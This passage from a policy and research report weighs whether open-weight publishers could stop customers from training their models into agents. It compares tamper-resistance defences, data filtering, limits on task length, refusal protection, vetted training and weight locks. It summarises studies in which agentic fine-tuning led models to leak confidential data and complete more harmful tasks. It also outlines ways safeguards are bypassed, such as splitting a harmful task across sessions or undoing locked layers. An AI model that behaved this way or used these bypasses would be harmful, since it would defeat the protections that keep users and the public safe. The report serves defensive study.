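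| TAR, biology | Llama-3-8B | Hazardous biology | Economics | Not tested | 64.7% |
| TAR, chemistry | Llama-3-8B | Hazardous chemistry | Economics | Not tested | 62.8% |
| SEAM | Llama-2-7B | Harmful answers | Judging film reviews (SST2) | 94.0% | 94.4% |
| SEAM | Llama-2-7B | Harmful answers | Sorting news (AGNEWS) | 90.0% | 89.7% |
| SEAM | Llama-2-7B | Harmful answers | School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 18.8% | 17.3% |
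| SEAM | Llama-2-7B | Harmful answers | Following instructions (AlpacaEval) | 40.4% | 43.7% |
| BECON | Llama-2-7B | Harmful answers | Judging film reviews (SST2) | 93.9% | 93.5% |
| BECON | Llama-2-7B | Harmful answers | Sorting news (AGNEWS) | 84.1% | 88.5% |
| BECON | Llama-2-7B | Harmful answers | School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 18.2% | 16.0% |

Most of the differences are too small to mean much. With about a thousand test problems, a score near 17% has a standard error of about one point, so the losses in arithmetic could be partly luck. The largest change in either comparison is a gain of more than four points in sorting news with BECON, and there is no obvious reason a defence against harmful answers would help with that.

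Arithmetic is the only permitted task on which both defences noticeably lowered the score, by 8% and 12% of the unprotected score. The drop may matter because these problems take two to eight steps to solve, while most of the other permitted tasks need only a one- or two-word answer. If protection tends to interfere with long chains of steps, it would harm agents more than classifiers.

However, the size of the loss depends on which model counts as unprotected. In another experiment, Nguyen and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B ordinary refusal training, then taught it arithmetic from clean data. It reached only 12.2%, so BECON's 16.0% looks like a gain. A publisher who would otherwise release a model with ordinary refusal training might reasonably conclude that BECON does not harm its customers' fine-tuning.

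These tests also don't measure how long training takes, although the trainability condition requires the protected model to need nearly the same number of steps as an unprotected one. They report only accuracy at the end of training, so a defence could double the length of every permitted training run, and roughly double the customer's computing bill, without changing the reported results.

The distance between the permitted tasks and the blocked target matters more. Sorting news is very different from giving advice on poisons, but Wang and colleagues also ran one test much closer to the boundary. They fine-tuned models on 2,000 harmless requests that sound dangerous, along the lines of asking how to kill a frozen computer program. The SEAM model's rate of wrongly refusing safe requests fell from 16% to 8%, while the unprotected model's fell from 24% to 14%. The SEAM model kept its general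 ability and still refused 98% of unsafe requests.

That result is the most encouraging one for selective defences, because the permitted requests shared much of their vocabulary with the blocked ones. But a careful reader can tell harmless requests from harmful ones by their content, and presumably the model can too. Nothing in the records of a well-behaved refund agent indicates what a model trained on them will do next.

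### What users lose before any fine-tuning

The performance loss for people who run the model without fine-tuning it follows a different pattern. TAR's scores below cover general knowledge outside the blocked subject, while the SEAM and BECON scores are simple averages over the same four benchmarks.

| Defence | Unprotected, as released | Protected, as released |
|---|---|---|
| TAR, biology | 67.3% | 54.7% |
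| TAR, chemistry | 68.2% | 56.5% |
| TAR, cybersecurity | 68.2% | 60.7% |
| SEAM | 51.6% | 50.8% |
| BECON | 55.0% | 53.7% |

TAR lost 10.6 points on average, a large loss for anyone who wants a knowledgeable assistant, but it could still learn economics. BECON's average loss was small, but it fell 4.6 points on a set of school science questions and gained 3.6 points on a test of truthfulness. None of these figures predicts how well a customer could train the model.

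Casper and colleagues report that the best defences have lasted only several hundred steps of adversarial fine-tuning when outside teams tested them, and that longer-lasting defences tend to greatly reduce the model's general knowledge and fluency.

### The best case is a subject the model never studied

The most durable results come from leaving material out of a model's initial training. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and others filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data, then trained models from scratch on the rest. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed, and they lost little ability in other subjects. Casper and colleagues note that filtering took less than 1% of the computing used to train the model, but also removed many harmless documents.

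Filtering should cause most customers little trouble. It doesn't alter the weights to obstruct fine-tuning or artificially flatten the loss, so a bank should be able to train a filtered model on customer service as usual. This is an inference from how filtering works, because good benchmark scores in other subjects don't measure how easily a model can be trained. A vaccine company would have more difficulty, because it would have to teach the model much of what the filter removed. But few companies need that knowledge, and those that do can probably afford the extra training.

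Agentic skill has almost none of the features that make this kind of filtering work. As the refund example showed, the records that teach it have no common subject to filter by. Even if a publisher removed everything containing tool calls, the training data would still include many accounts of people making plans, checking their work and trying again. Casper and colleagues list as an open problem whether models can learn unsafe capabilities from data that a filter has passed as harmless.

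Knowledge of a science also consists of many separate facts. Teaching a model how one virus enters a cell doesn't teach it how to grow another, so restoring the whole subject takes a lot of text. An agent's basic habits are fewer, and they recur in almost every record. The 78 examples that improved GLM-4.5 as an agent came to about 3.3 million tokens, roughly a ninetieth of what the filtered biology models withstood. That gap is very large, though GLM-4.5 already had plenty of agentic training, and a model without any might need more examples.

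The evidence on filtering other targets is less favourable. According to Casper and colleagues, filtering out a whole field of science or engineering can build a durable safeguard, but filtering for simpler tendencies, such as toxic language or willingness to answer harmful requests, does not. They leave open whether filtering works for skills closely tied to useful ones, such as attacking and defending computer systems. Acting over many steps seems to belong in that group, because it is part tendency and part skill, and useful work depends on it.

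Even in biology, someone can supply the facts that filtering removed. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could answer questions about biological threats when the prompt included a text with the answer. The equivalent for agents would be a surrounding program that gives the model instructions at each step, and filtering training data doesn't prevent anyone from writing one.

### If ordinary trajectories were the blocked target

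If a publisher applied one of these defences to agentic learning, using refunds, bug repairs and bookings as examples of what to block, a customer could probably still fine-tune the model for summaries or classification. The permitted tasks in the SEAM and BECON tests were similar, and the defences reduced performance on them only slightly or not at all.

If TAR were used to block learning from refund records, a shop fine-tuning a model to handle refunds would get the results meant for attackers. In one simulated attack on the biology block, the loss stayed above 7 for all 1,000 steps, which corresponds to giving the right next token a probability of less than one in a thousand. Tamirisa and colleagues also found that when TAR succeeds in keeping the blocked knowledge out, the attacked model does badly at everything else. They consider this acceptable because preserving the model's other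 abilities is the attacker's problem, but in this case the shop would have that problem too.

Wang and colleagues show in more detail how this would affect a customer. They trained protected and unprotected models on 1,000 harmful examples at several learning rates and repeated each run 20 times. For the shop, the columns on blocked behaviour can serve as a proxy for how well the model learned to handle refunds.

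| Learning rate | Blocked behaviour, unprotected | Blocked behaviour, SEAM | General ability, unprotected | General ability, SEAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 47.3 | 2.6 | 51.7 | 47.9 |
| 0.00005 | 77.5 | 3.1 | 50.6 | 42.7 |
| 0.00008 | 80.4 | 5.5 | 49.7 | 39.3 |
| 0.0001 | 78.8 | 0.2 | 49.8 | 25.8 |
| 0.0002 | 79.5 | 0.0 | 50.2 | 26.6 |

At the gentlest setting, the shop's model would get slightly worse and learn almost nothing about refunds. Raising the rate would not help, because at the two highest rates general ability falls to about chance. The shop could not foresee this from the released model's benchmark scores, because SEAM barely changes them.

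Smaller amounts of agentic data might do less damage. Wang and colleagues trained a SEAM model on ordinary instructions mixed with harmful examples, which made up a fifth of the data. The model kept its general ability but learned very little of the harmful behaviour, scoring 9.5 against 76.6 for the unprotected model. A company that added some refund records to a large set of ordinary conversations might therefore get a good conversational model that still could not handle refunds.

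Leaving refunds out of the examples to block might not protect the shop's fine-tuning either. Wang and colleagues built one version of SEAM from seven categories of harmful content and attacked it with the other seven, and the model still self-destructed. A defender against harmful content wants this, because attackers will use whatever the defender left out. If agentic learning generalized in the same way, fine-tuning on refunds could also trigger a defence built from bug repairs and bookings.

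The publisher could try to protect the shop by adding refund records to the set of ordinary data that SEAM is supposed to preserve. Wang and colleagues do not consider this case, but their formula shows the difficulty. Suppose half the ordinary set is now trajectories like the blocked ones, and that the gradients on trajectories and on conversation both have length G, with similarity c. Then

g_blocked · g_general = G² × (1 + c) / 2

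Since c is never below −1, the result is never negative, so SEAM cannot make the two gradients oppose each other and the trap no longer works. It can work again if the gradient on conversation is much longer than the other, but then training on refunds makes the model worse at conversation, as before.

All this assumes that a trap built for harmful answers would work equally well for agentic skill, which it might not. When Wang and colleagues plotted the gradients for one part of the unprotected model, harmful and ordinary data already differed clearly along the main axis of variation, and SEAM could use that difference. Trajectories and ordinary instructions may have more in common, because both teach a model to do what somebody has asked. SEAM might then damage the model while setting the trap, or fail to set it, in which case the customer and everyone else could still train the model as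 an agent.

Wang and colleagues found a destroyed model extremely hard to restore, but if the trap did work, the shop could download the original weights again. It would lose what it had spent on the failed run and on finding out why the run failed.

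## Could a narrower block spare most customers?

A publisher could spare many customers by blocking only part of agentic learning, but designs that spare more customers generally do less to keep the model non-agentic. The table lists five designs.

| What the publisher restricts | What customers could still train | Does the model stay non-agentic? |
|---|---|---|
| Training on one subject, such as offensive hacking | Agents for all other work | No, the aim becomes preventing one kind of misuse |
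| Training on long tasks | Agents for short tasks | Mostly |
| Training that removes refusals | Any agent that still refuses harmful requests | No, the aim becomes well-behaved agents |
| Who may train | Whatever the provider approves | Yes, except for approved customers |
| Agentic data in the original training | Anything | Only until somebody trains it |

Each design also has to pass three practical tests. A developer must be able to define what is blocked in terms of data or rewards, the block should affect few legitimate users, and nobody should be able to assemble the blocked skill from permitted pieces.

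### One subject, such as offensive hacking

Blocking a subject is close to what existing defences do. TAR, for instance, has a version for cybersecurity knowledge. Text about breaking into computers has a recognizable vocabulary, so a publisher can collect examples to block, and a shop training a model to handle refunds would use nothing like them. If most of the harm from open agents came from a few subjects, blocking those would prevent much of it with little effect on everyone else.

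People who work in computer security would lose the most. A firm that tests its clients' defences wants an agent that scans a network, finds a weak point and proves it by getting in. An intruder wants the same agent. Both could train it on a practice network, with a reward of 1 for reading a secret file. The firm has its clients' permission, but that is recorded in a contract, not in the training data, so a block would slow both equally.

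A model could also learn much of the skill from permitted training. An agent that repairs bugs already reads unfamiliar programs, finds the input that makes one fail, and tries again when its first idea is wrong. It may still lack knowledge of particular weaknesses, but a user can put that in the prompt. Supplying missing knowledge this way worked for the filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues built. It is unclear how well a bug-repair agent could hack with a manual in its prompt.

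### Why sorting by content can fail

A publisher or a fine-tuning service might hope to remove only the harmful trajectories. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (Dixit, 2026) tested something close to this. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote tool-call records of ordinary tasks in which the agent sometimes also did something harmful. In one, an agent that analyses students' coursework also slows down another service's program on the same computer. Gemini then made a second dataset by removing the harmful steps, and a third by writing harmless records from the start.

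Dixit fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on about 1,000 examples of each kind, then put the models in a fictional scenario 1,000 times and counted how often they leaked confidential information.

| Training data | Runs with a leak |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 4.6% |
| Records with harmful actions | 24.9% |
| The same records with harmful actions removed | 24.6% |
| Harmless from the start, written by Gemini | 15.5% |
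| Harmless from the start, written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.0% |
| ToolACE, a public tool-use dataset | 7.3% |

Removing the harmful actions made almost no difference. Dixit calls this "phantom transfer" and suggests that the instruction to write harmful behaviour left traces throughout the records, perhaps in the choice or order of tools. Alternatively, cutting out steps may have left odd gaps that affected the model. Cutting random steps from the harmless records would have tested this, but Dixit did not do so.

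A reviewer who sorted trajectories by reading them would have approved a dataset that made the model leak five times as often. Knowing which model wrote the records, and with what instructions, would have been a better guide. A hosted service could ask its customers for that information, but people who download weights don't have to tell anyone what they train on. A stricter rule that blocked all data that increased leaking would also block the harmless records, and so probably a lot of ordinary business data.

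However, the experiment measured a tendency to leak, not skill at agentic tasks, so it doesn't show that hacking skill would get past a filter. Dixit used one model and one prompt per scenario, and trained by example only. In separate tests for scheming, none of the models schemed.

*Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) reports a related effect. The researchers gave agents skills drawn from benign trajectories and repeated a set of harmful requests. Of 151 runs that had originally contained no safety violation, 50 contained one when repeated with the skills. Some of those would probably have changed on a second attempt even without the skills, so the figure may overstate their effect.

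### Long tasks

A limit on task length would preserve more of the original aim than the other blocks on learning. The Scientist AI was proposed out of concern about systems that pursue goals over many steps, and the refund in the earlier example took only six steps. If a model could learn to handle refunds but not month-long projects, most shops would be satisfied and the publisher would still block the kind of agency it fears most.

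There is good evidence that long tasks need skills that short ones do not teach. *h1* (Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025) chained school arithmetic problems so that each answer became a number in the next problem. Its 3-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 82.8% of single problems. If errors were independent, the model should have solved about 69% of two-problem chains (0.828 × 0.828), but it solved only 35%. Reinforcement learning on single problems raised its score on those to 86.8% but left its score on four-problem chains at 6.7%. The model apparently also had to learn to keep track of intermediate results.

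In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer*, Nie, Lan and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern with tools. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on four-step jobs that involved sorting and filtering tables. It then completed 20 out of 20 new four-step jobs, 5 out of 20 eight-step jobs, and no sixteen-step jobs.

Customers with short tasks may also have less to gain from agentic training. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) compares trained models with their starting models under different limits on the number of turns. The trained models' advantage grew as the limit rose, and with few turns the starting model did better on some tasks.

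The same result suggests that a length limit would affect the customers who gain most from agentic training. The limit would spare the shop but probably not Cursor, whose agent works on large coding tasks.

"Long" is also hard to define. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) points out that existing tests measure length in incompatible ways, including by tool calls, reasoning steps and duration. A refund could take six tool calls and still produce a very long record if the shop has a forty-page policy.

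A limit on the length of training records would be easy to define but also easy to get around. Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, trained Qwen3-8B on about 59,000 records of command-line work, each cut off after a fixed number of tokens, and then gave the model eight attempts at each test task.

| Tokens kept from each record | Successful attempts | Tasks solved at least once | Successes that involved recovering from an error |
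|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 78 | 24 | 61 |
| 8,192 | 97 | 25 | 72 |
| 12,288 | 111 | 29 | 82 |
| 16,384 | 110 | 26 | 83 |

With the shortest records, the model tended to give up too early, but it still had 70% as many successes as the best version. Dang and colleagues don't give a score for the model before training, so it is unclear how many of the 78 successes came from the training. A trainer could also keep the rest of each record by cutting it into several short ones. *KLong* (2026) already splits trajectories this way to train agents for tasks too long for a model to read at once.

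A limit on the task itself would be harder to get around, but some skill would still carry over. When Motwani and colleagues trained their model on chains of up to three problems, its accuracy rose from 6.7% to 15.6% on four-problem chains and from zero to 3.3% on six-problem chains. These were arithmetic problems in a single prompt, and agents may behave differently.

Software around the model can also turn a long task into a series of short ones. The model that Nie and colleagues had trained on four-step jobs completed 18 out of 20 sixteen-step jobs when the surrounding program showed it the contents of only the tables needed for the next step. But the program already had the correct next step and gave the model only two actions to choose from, so the program did much of the planning. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) goes further, using a separate model call for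 each tiny subtask and checks to catch mistakes. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, with a known solution method.

Open-ended work is much harder to divide up in advance, so a length limit might work best against the projects that worry the publisher most. According to *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), one of the most important open measurement problems in the field is how much of the ability to do long tasks lies in the model and how much in the software around it.

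It is also unclear how a defence would act on length. The loss has the same form at the fortieth step as at the fourth, but the model has more earlier text to read. A developer could try to stop the model from learning to use long histories, but that would probably also hurt customers who want summaries of long documents.

### Refusals

A publisher could let anyone train any kind of agent and protect only the model's refusals of harmful requests. This behavior is relatively easy to define, since SEAM and BECON already separate refusing from complying. The shop, the hospital and Cursor could all train normally. Protecting refusals would help because ordinary agentic training can make models more likely to comply with harmful requests, but it would not stop the model from becoming agentic.

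*Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (Hahm, Min and colleagues, 2025) trained models on harmless records of web browsing and coding. It tested them on ordinary tasks, then on harmful ones such as illegal file sharing. Each cell in the table gives the rate before and after training.

| Model | Training | Ordinary tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
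| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Web | 2.4% → 22.4% | 23.8% → 61.9% | 31.8% → 7.9% |
| GLM-4-9B-Chat | Web | 5.5% → 17.0% | 27.0% → 54.0% | 3.2% → 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Web | 3.0% → 7.3% | 14.3% → 57.1% | 3.2% → 12.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Code | 71.8% → 71.8% | 43.4% → 66.1% | 15.2% → 2.6% |
| GLM-4-9B-Chat | Code | 22.6% → 72.6% | 63.3% → 72.4% | 13.7% → 1.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Code | 70.2% → 85.5% | 58.3% → 86.0% | 6.0% → 3.1% |
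| GPT-4o-mini | Code | 41.1% → 70.2% | 30.1% → 42.0% | 40.1% → 37.0% |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | Code | 50.8% → 83.9% | 50.2% → 77.8% | 19.9% → 3.2% |

Every model completed more harmful tasks after training, but not always because it refused fewer. In web browsing, GLM and Qwen refused slightly more often but completed two to four times as many harmful tasks, presumably because they had become better at using websites. Protecting the few refusals these models had would not have prevented this increase. In coding, Llama seems more to have become less cautious, since it completed many more harmful tasks without getting better at ordinary ones.

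Hahm and colleagues' remedy, PING, adds a short text to the start of each of the agent's responses. They noticed that Llama's refusals nearly always began with words like "I cannot", and that the first few words largely determined what followed. Starting every response with "I can't" made the web agent refuse all the harmful tasks, but cut its success on ordinary ones from 22.4% to 10.3%. PING therefore searches for a better opening. A language model proposes five candidates per round for 20 rounds. The researchers score each candidate on success at ordinary tasks and refusal of harmful ones, and use the best to guide the next round.

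PING raised refusals of harmful tasks by an average of 68.3 percentage points for web agents and 44.6 for coding agents, while success on ordinary tasks fell by only 1.8 points. It worked less well on some models. For example, the Llama coding agent refused only 35.6% of harmful tasks even with PING.

Training by reward can cause a similar problem that ordinary tests miss. Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, trained Qwen and Llama models to answer harmless questions with a search engine. The trained models refused harmful requests about as often as before. But if a user told them to begin with "I need to search for more information", they made a series of harmful searches, and the safety score of their searches fell by as much as 69% relative to the original models. The researchers then identified an internal direction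 associated with harmful searches and lowered the reward when the model's internal state moved in that direction. This restored the original level of safety within 200 training steps, with 0.3% more computing and no loss of accuracy.

Safety and skill can improve together. *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a training method that cut compliance with requests for fraud from 75.0% to 14.1%. On email tasks in another test, the same method raised task success from 11.8% to 37.6% and cut successful attacks on the agent from 84.0% to 56.2%. Ordinary training may not always damage safety. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that earlier safety training can survive training agents to be helpful, contrary to its initial hypothesis that this would dramatically reduce their safety.

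Cruder methods disrupt much more harmless use. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) reports that pushing three models' internal states towards refusal eliminated 82% to 90% of their harmless tool calls at the strongest usable setting. Even a precise method could block legitimate work by security testers and fraud investigators, because many of their requests sound harmful.

These remedies mostly depend on the trainer's cooperation. A careful company would willingly use PING or a reward penalty, but a criminal who had downloaded the weights would leave them out. A defence like SEAM would have to make the refusals hard to remove, and its published tests did not involve agents. Huang and colleagues protected refusals during agentic reinforcement learning, but their method only works if the provider controls the training.

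Someone could also get harmful work done without making any request that the model would refuse. A fraudster could ask one session to list a company's finance staff, another to learn the style of its invoices, and a third to write a polite payment reminder. Refusals also don't protect against an agent with goals of its own, since there may be no harmful request to refuse. That risk was the original reason for wanting a non-agentic model.

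### Vetted training

A provider could restrict which customers may train the model instead of which data they may use. Like an export licence, this can take account of who the customer is, which no block on data can do.

The simplest version is hosted fine-tuning, where customers send data or a reward function and the provider trains the model on its own servers. In *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, Hoscilowicz (2026) describes keeping the weights private, with or without this service, as the only widely deployed way to let builders shape a model while making it harder for attackers to do so. The provider can also watch for misuse and withdraw a model that turns out badly. It could start with hosted fine-tuning and release the weights later, which Casper and colleagues call staged deployment.

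Hosting would still exclude companies that cannot share their data or, like Cursor, may not want to depend on a competitor. A new or foreign firm might struggle to prove it is trustworthy. Someone could also pass the vetting and then assemble a general agent from several ordinary jobs, although the provider would at least see all of them. The provider would also face the content problem that Dixit found, and would need a defence like Huang and colleagues' against customers who train away refusals.

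A provider that only hosts its model gives up the benefits of releasing weights. A compromise would be to publish weights that anyone can run but few can afford to change, while approved customers train an unlocked copy on the provider's servers. Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues (2026) built such a lock at Apple, described in *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*. The lock relies on a difference between running a model and training it. A computer running the model can discard each layer's intermediate results once the next layer has used them, but training needs those results again to calculate the gradient, so the computer has to store or recompute them.

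The lock replaces certain parts of the model with chains of 140 to 150 thin layers that do nearly the same calculation with about the same number of parameters. Running the chains takes fairly little compute, but training them takes much more memory and is often unstable. In tests on Qwen3-0.6B, the locked model never matched the original's best result, and training it to its own best took at least 6.4 times as much compute as training the original to the same level.

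People who only run the model would also get a somewhat less accurate and slower one. The small model's score on a general-knowledge test fell from 40.3% to 36.8%. An 8-billion-parameter model with the strongest lock took 1.2 to 2.4 times as long to read a prompt, depending on the prompt's length.

Sakamoto and colleagues say that the lock raises the cost of harmless training as much as harmful training. Approved customers could avoid that cost through hosted training. But multiplying the cost by 6.4 is unlikely to stop a determined criminal. Even if all of the $1,300 that Shen and colleagues estimate for adapting a coding agent went on training, the lock would raise it to only about $8,300. Someone could also convert the thin layers back into ordinary ones for roughly what the lock cost to make, then publish the result.

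Stronger locks are not ready for large language models. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them, so users could run a model without seeing its weights. Hoscilowicz notes that this is still orders of magnitude too slow. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) instead keeps a small set of influential weights in protected hardware as a key. Approved users can fine-tune those weights as successfully as if the model were unlocked, but without the key the model's accuracy falls almost to chance. A model locked this way is a licensed product rather than an open model. The paper leaves large language models to future work.

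### Leaving agentic data out

In the last design, the publisher leaves agentic records out of the original training and releases a model that hasn't been trained to act as an agent. This is the natural choice for a predictor like the Scientist AI. Like other filtering, it does nothing to block fine-tuning, but it should reduce the risk that the model already acts like an agent on release.

A publisher can draw the line fairly easily by form, but a filter would miss ordinary writing about planning and remove some harmless material, such as software manuals with sample commands.

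Customers who want agents would have to start with a model that is less capable as an agent. Cursor could afford the extra training, but a small firm that expected to adapt a capable agent for $1,300 might first have to build one, perhaps by training the model on demonstrations before any reward training.

However, training data for the missing skill is easy to assemble from public records, and only one person has to do the work and publish the result. The protection depends on how much training the model needs to catch up, which is still unknown. Few people could afford to train on hundreds of billions of tokens, but almost anyone could if a few thousand trajectories were enough.

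A publisher could combine this design with a lock and hosted training. Outsiders would then have to teach the model to act from scratch, at several times the normal cost. The shop could send its refund records to the provider and get a working agent back, but a hospital that isn't allowed to send its records to anyone would face the same higher cost as outsiders.

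## Would developers adopt such a defence, or could they be made to?

Companies that sell open-weight models probably won't choose to block agentic fine-tuning, because they advertise their models as agents and encourage customers to train them further. A law could force them to add a block, but it would do little good unless it covered nearly every developer of comparable models. A nonprofit that publishes a predictor for people who want answers is more likely to adopt one.

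### What developers gain by publishing weights

Moonshot's first Kimi model was closed, and it drew so little interest that the company published the weights of later ones, according to Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope*. Programmers then found the open models good and cheap for coding, and the attention helped Moonshot with customers and investors. Publishing weights also eases Moonshot's shortage of computing power, because other companies can serve the customers it has no room for. It had to pause new sign-ups around the launch of Kimi K3 in July 2026. Some customers who would never send sensitive data to a Chinese company will also run its model on their own machines.

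Moonshot would get most of these benefits even if nobody trained its models further, but its reaction to Composer 2 suggests that it values customization too. After users discovered that Cursor had built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, Moonshot said in a statement, reproduced by the programmer Willison (2026), that it was proud to have provided the foundation. It described Cursor's extra pretraining and reinforcement learning as "the open model ecosystem we love to support". A block on agentic fine-tuning would have ruled out the reinforcement learning. Moonshot also had a business reason to be gracious, since Cursor was using the model under an authorized commercial partnership.

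Amazon released Ergo, its first open-weight model, on 1 December 2026. *AWS unveils Ergo, its US-made, open-weight AI model* (Moore, 2026) reports the company's explanation that customers like to decide where a model runs and to customize it with their own data. Amazon rents out the computers, so it can profit whether customers use its model or another company's. In 2025 it began offering OpenAI's gpt-oss models. Its announcement, *OpenAI open weight models available today on AWS*, recommended them for agentic work and advertised Amazon's tools for fine-tuning them.

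Customization is most central to the business of Mistral, a French company. Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral Small 4* (2026) promises "open, accessible, and customizable AI". In *Mistral closes in on Big AI rivals*, Mistral's Guillaume Lample argues that small models can handle the great majority of business tasks, especially after fine-tuning, and says that customers come to Mistral for that fine-tuning. Because Mistral sells this service, his claims are weak evidence of how much customers need it, but they are good evidence of what Mistral would lose by adopting such a defence.

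None of these statements gives the share of revenue that depends on agentic fine-tuning. That share could be small, because the newest open models can already act as agents at release. Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model* describes Ergo as a model for software engineering and automated multi-step tasks, and many customers may never train it.

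That fact also makes a block pointless for these companies. If Amazon had blocked agentic fine-tuning of Ergo, anyone could still have used Ergo as an agent, and only the customers who wanted to adapt it would have lost anything. A block makes sense only on a model that does not already act as an agent, so Amazon, Mistral and Moonshot would have to give up a selling point of their main products before a block became useful to them.

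### What the licences restrict

Developers do put restrictions on their open models, but on a different activity.

| Model | Weights released | Further training | Selling access to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Licence covers modified versions | Separate agreement if the seller's revenue exceeds $20 million in 12 months |
| Mistral Large 4 | October 2026 | Allowed | Separate commercial licence |
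| Ergo | December 2026 | Allowed | Restricted for companies with revenue above $20 million a year |

The Kimi terms come from the licence text that Willison (2026) quotes in a July post. An earlier Kimi licence required only that very large businesses display the model's name. The Mistral terms come from news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, and the limit on reselling Ergo comes from ABC Money's *Amazon launches Ergo, a 1.1 trillion-parameter open AI model* (2026).

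All three developers want to stop large cloud companies from selling their models without a deal, but allow customers to modify the weights. This would make sense if they see rival hosts as a threat to revenue and fine-tuning as a reason to choose their model.

The same commercial motive could one day lead developers to lock their models against training. A company that already charges hosts might also want to charge for fine-tuning, and the lock that Sakamoto and colleagues built at Apple would let it do so. But the company would then unlock the model for anyone who paid, including customers who wanted agents. The lock would also annoy customers who chose open weights to avoid depending on a supplier.

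### What developers have done so far

Casper and colleagues checked what the ten most-downloaded organizations that released language models in 2025 had each written about safety for their most popular language model. The table shows how much they found.

| Model | Developer | Filtering training data for safety | Testing after harmful fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | A few sentences | Nothing |
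| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | Nothing | Nothing |
| Gemma 3 | Google | A few sentences | Nothing |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI | A paragraph | A separate paper |
| Nemotron-Nano | NVIDIA | A paragraph | Nothing |
| Granite 3.3 | IBM | A section | Nothing |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | A paragraph | Nothing |
| EXAONE-Deep | LG AI Research | Nothing | Nothing |
| LLaDA-8B | GSAI-ML | Nothing | Nothing |
| GLM-4.5 | Z.ai | Nothing | Nothing |

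None of the ten mentioned training resistance or a staged release. The survey measures how much developers wrote, not how well they did the work, and a developer may have taken precautions without describing them. Some of the passages on filtering concern later rounds of training, which probably matter less for durability than the first.

OpenAI went furthest by testing how dangerous gpt-oss could become after adversarial fine-tuning. Such a test can give a developer reason to cancel a release, but it doesn't make the released weights harder to fine-tune. In the same research, OpenAI found that one way of filtering the training data had been ineffective for gpt-oss, although O'Brien and colleagues had success filtering data for their own models.

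Casper and colleagues offer three explanations for developers' silence about these techniques: developers may not use them, may use them without saying so, or may lack methods that work. The third explanation is plausible for training resistance, especially against agentic fine-tuning, for which no published defence seems to exist. The silence is therefore weak evidence that developers would reject a good defence. However, Casper and colleagues add that private companies currently have limited incentives to research and build strong safeguards for open models.

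Mistral took more care than most with Large 4. It opened a preview on its own servers in early October 2026 and published the weights on 29 October. The Tribune's *Mistral launches 1-trillion-parameter Large 4 model, plans open-weight release by month-end* reports that, in between, Mistral tested the model with cybersecurity companies, vetted partners and state authorities. Cybernews' *Mistral unveils Le Chonk as alternative to top AI models* adds that the testers were to get a version with fewer safety restrictions, which better shows what the model could do if misused. Mistral also reports that Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious requests about cyberattacks.

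Mistral concedes that the model could still help with real attacks. Its vice-president of science, Pierre Stock, told Reuters that publishing the weights guarantees users lasting access but makes it very hard to restrict anyone (Arab 48, *نموذج ذكاء اصطناعي أوروبي بتريليون معامل يدخل مرحلة الإتاحة المفتوحة*, 2026). So Mistral keeps a specialized version, which is better at finding and exploiting weaknesses, for partners that pass checks and sign a contract. They may test only systems they own or have permission to test. Mistral thus uses the vetted access described earlier for its most dangerous variant, while leaving the public one open to training.

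News reports on Large 4 and Ergo mention no training resistance. But Amazon attaches an acceptable use policy to Ergo's licence, and a company with lawyers will probably comply with it.

### One unblocked model is enough

Because people can switch to a comparable model without a block, the value of blocking one model depends on what else is available. A rough test compares what the block prevents with what it costs:

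benefit = (1 − a) × d × H

cost = s × l × V

Here a is the chance that an equivalent unblocked model exists. If none exists, H is the total harm that people converting the model into a harmful agent would do without the block, and d is the share of those people whom the block deters. V is the model's value to all its users, s is the share of that value that comes from customers training agents, and l is the part of their value that those customers lose because of the block.

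These numbers are invented. Let H and V both be 100, d be 0.3, s be 0.2 and l be 0.5. The cost is then 0.2 × 0.5 × 100 = 10, whatever a is.

| Chance of an equivalent unblocked model (a) | Benefit | Cost | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3 | 10 | −7 |
| 0.67 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 27 | 10 | 17 |

With these numbers, the block is worthwhile only if a is below about two thirds. A larger harm, H, would raise that limit. If H were 1,000 units, the benefit would be 30 even at a = 0.9. People who disagree about training resistance may simply disagree about H, which nobody can measure well.

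It is hard to lower *a* through voluntary adoption. If five other developers have comparable models and each independently adds a block with a probability of 0.8, the probability that all five do so is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, which makes *a* about 0.67. At that level, the first publisher's block only just breaks even. If each developer adds a block with a probability of 0.5, the probability that all five do so is about 0.03, and the benefit of the first publisher's block is less than one unit. An unlocked copy of the blocked model would count as an equivalent, so *a* also depends on whether anyone breaks the block and publishes the result.

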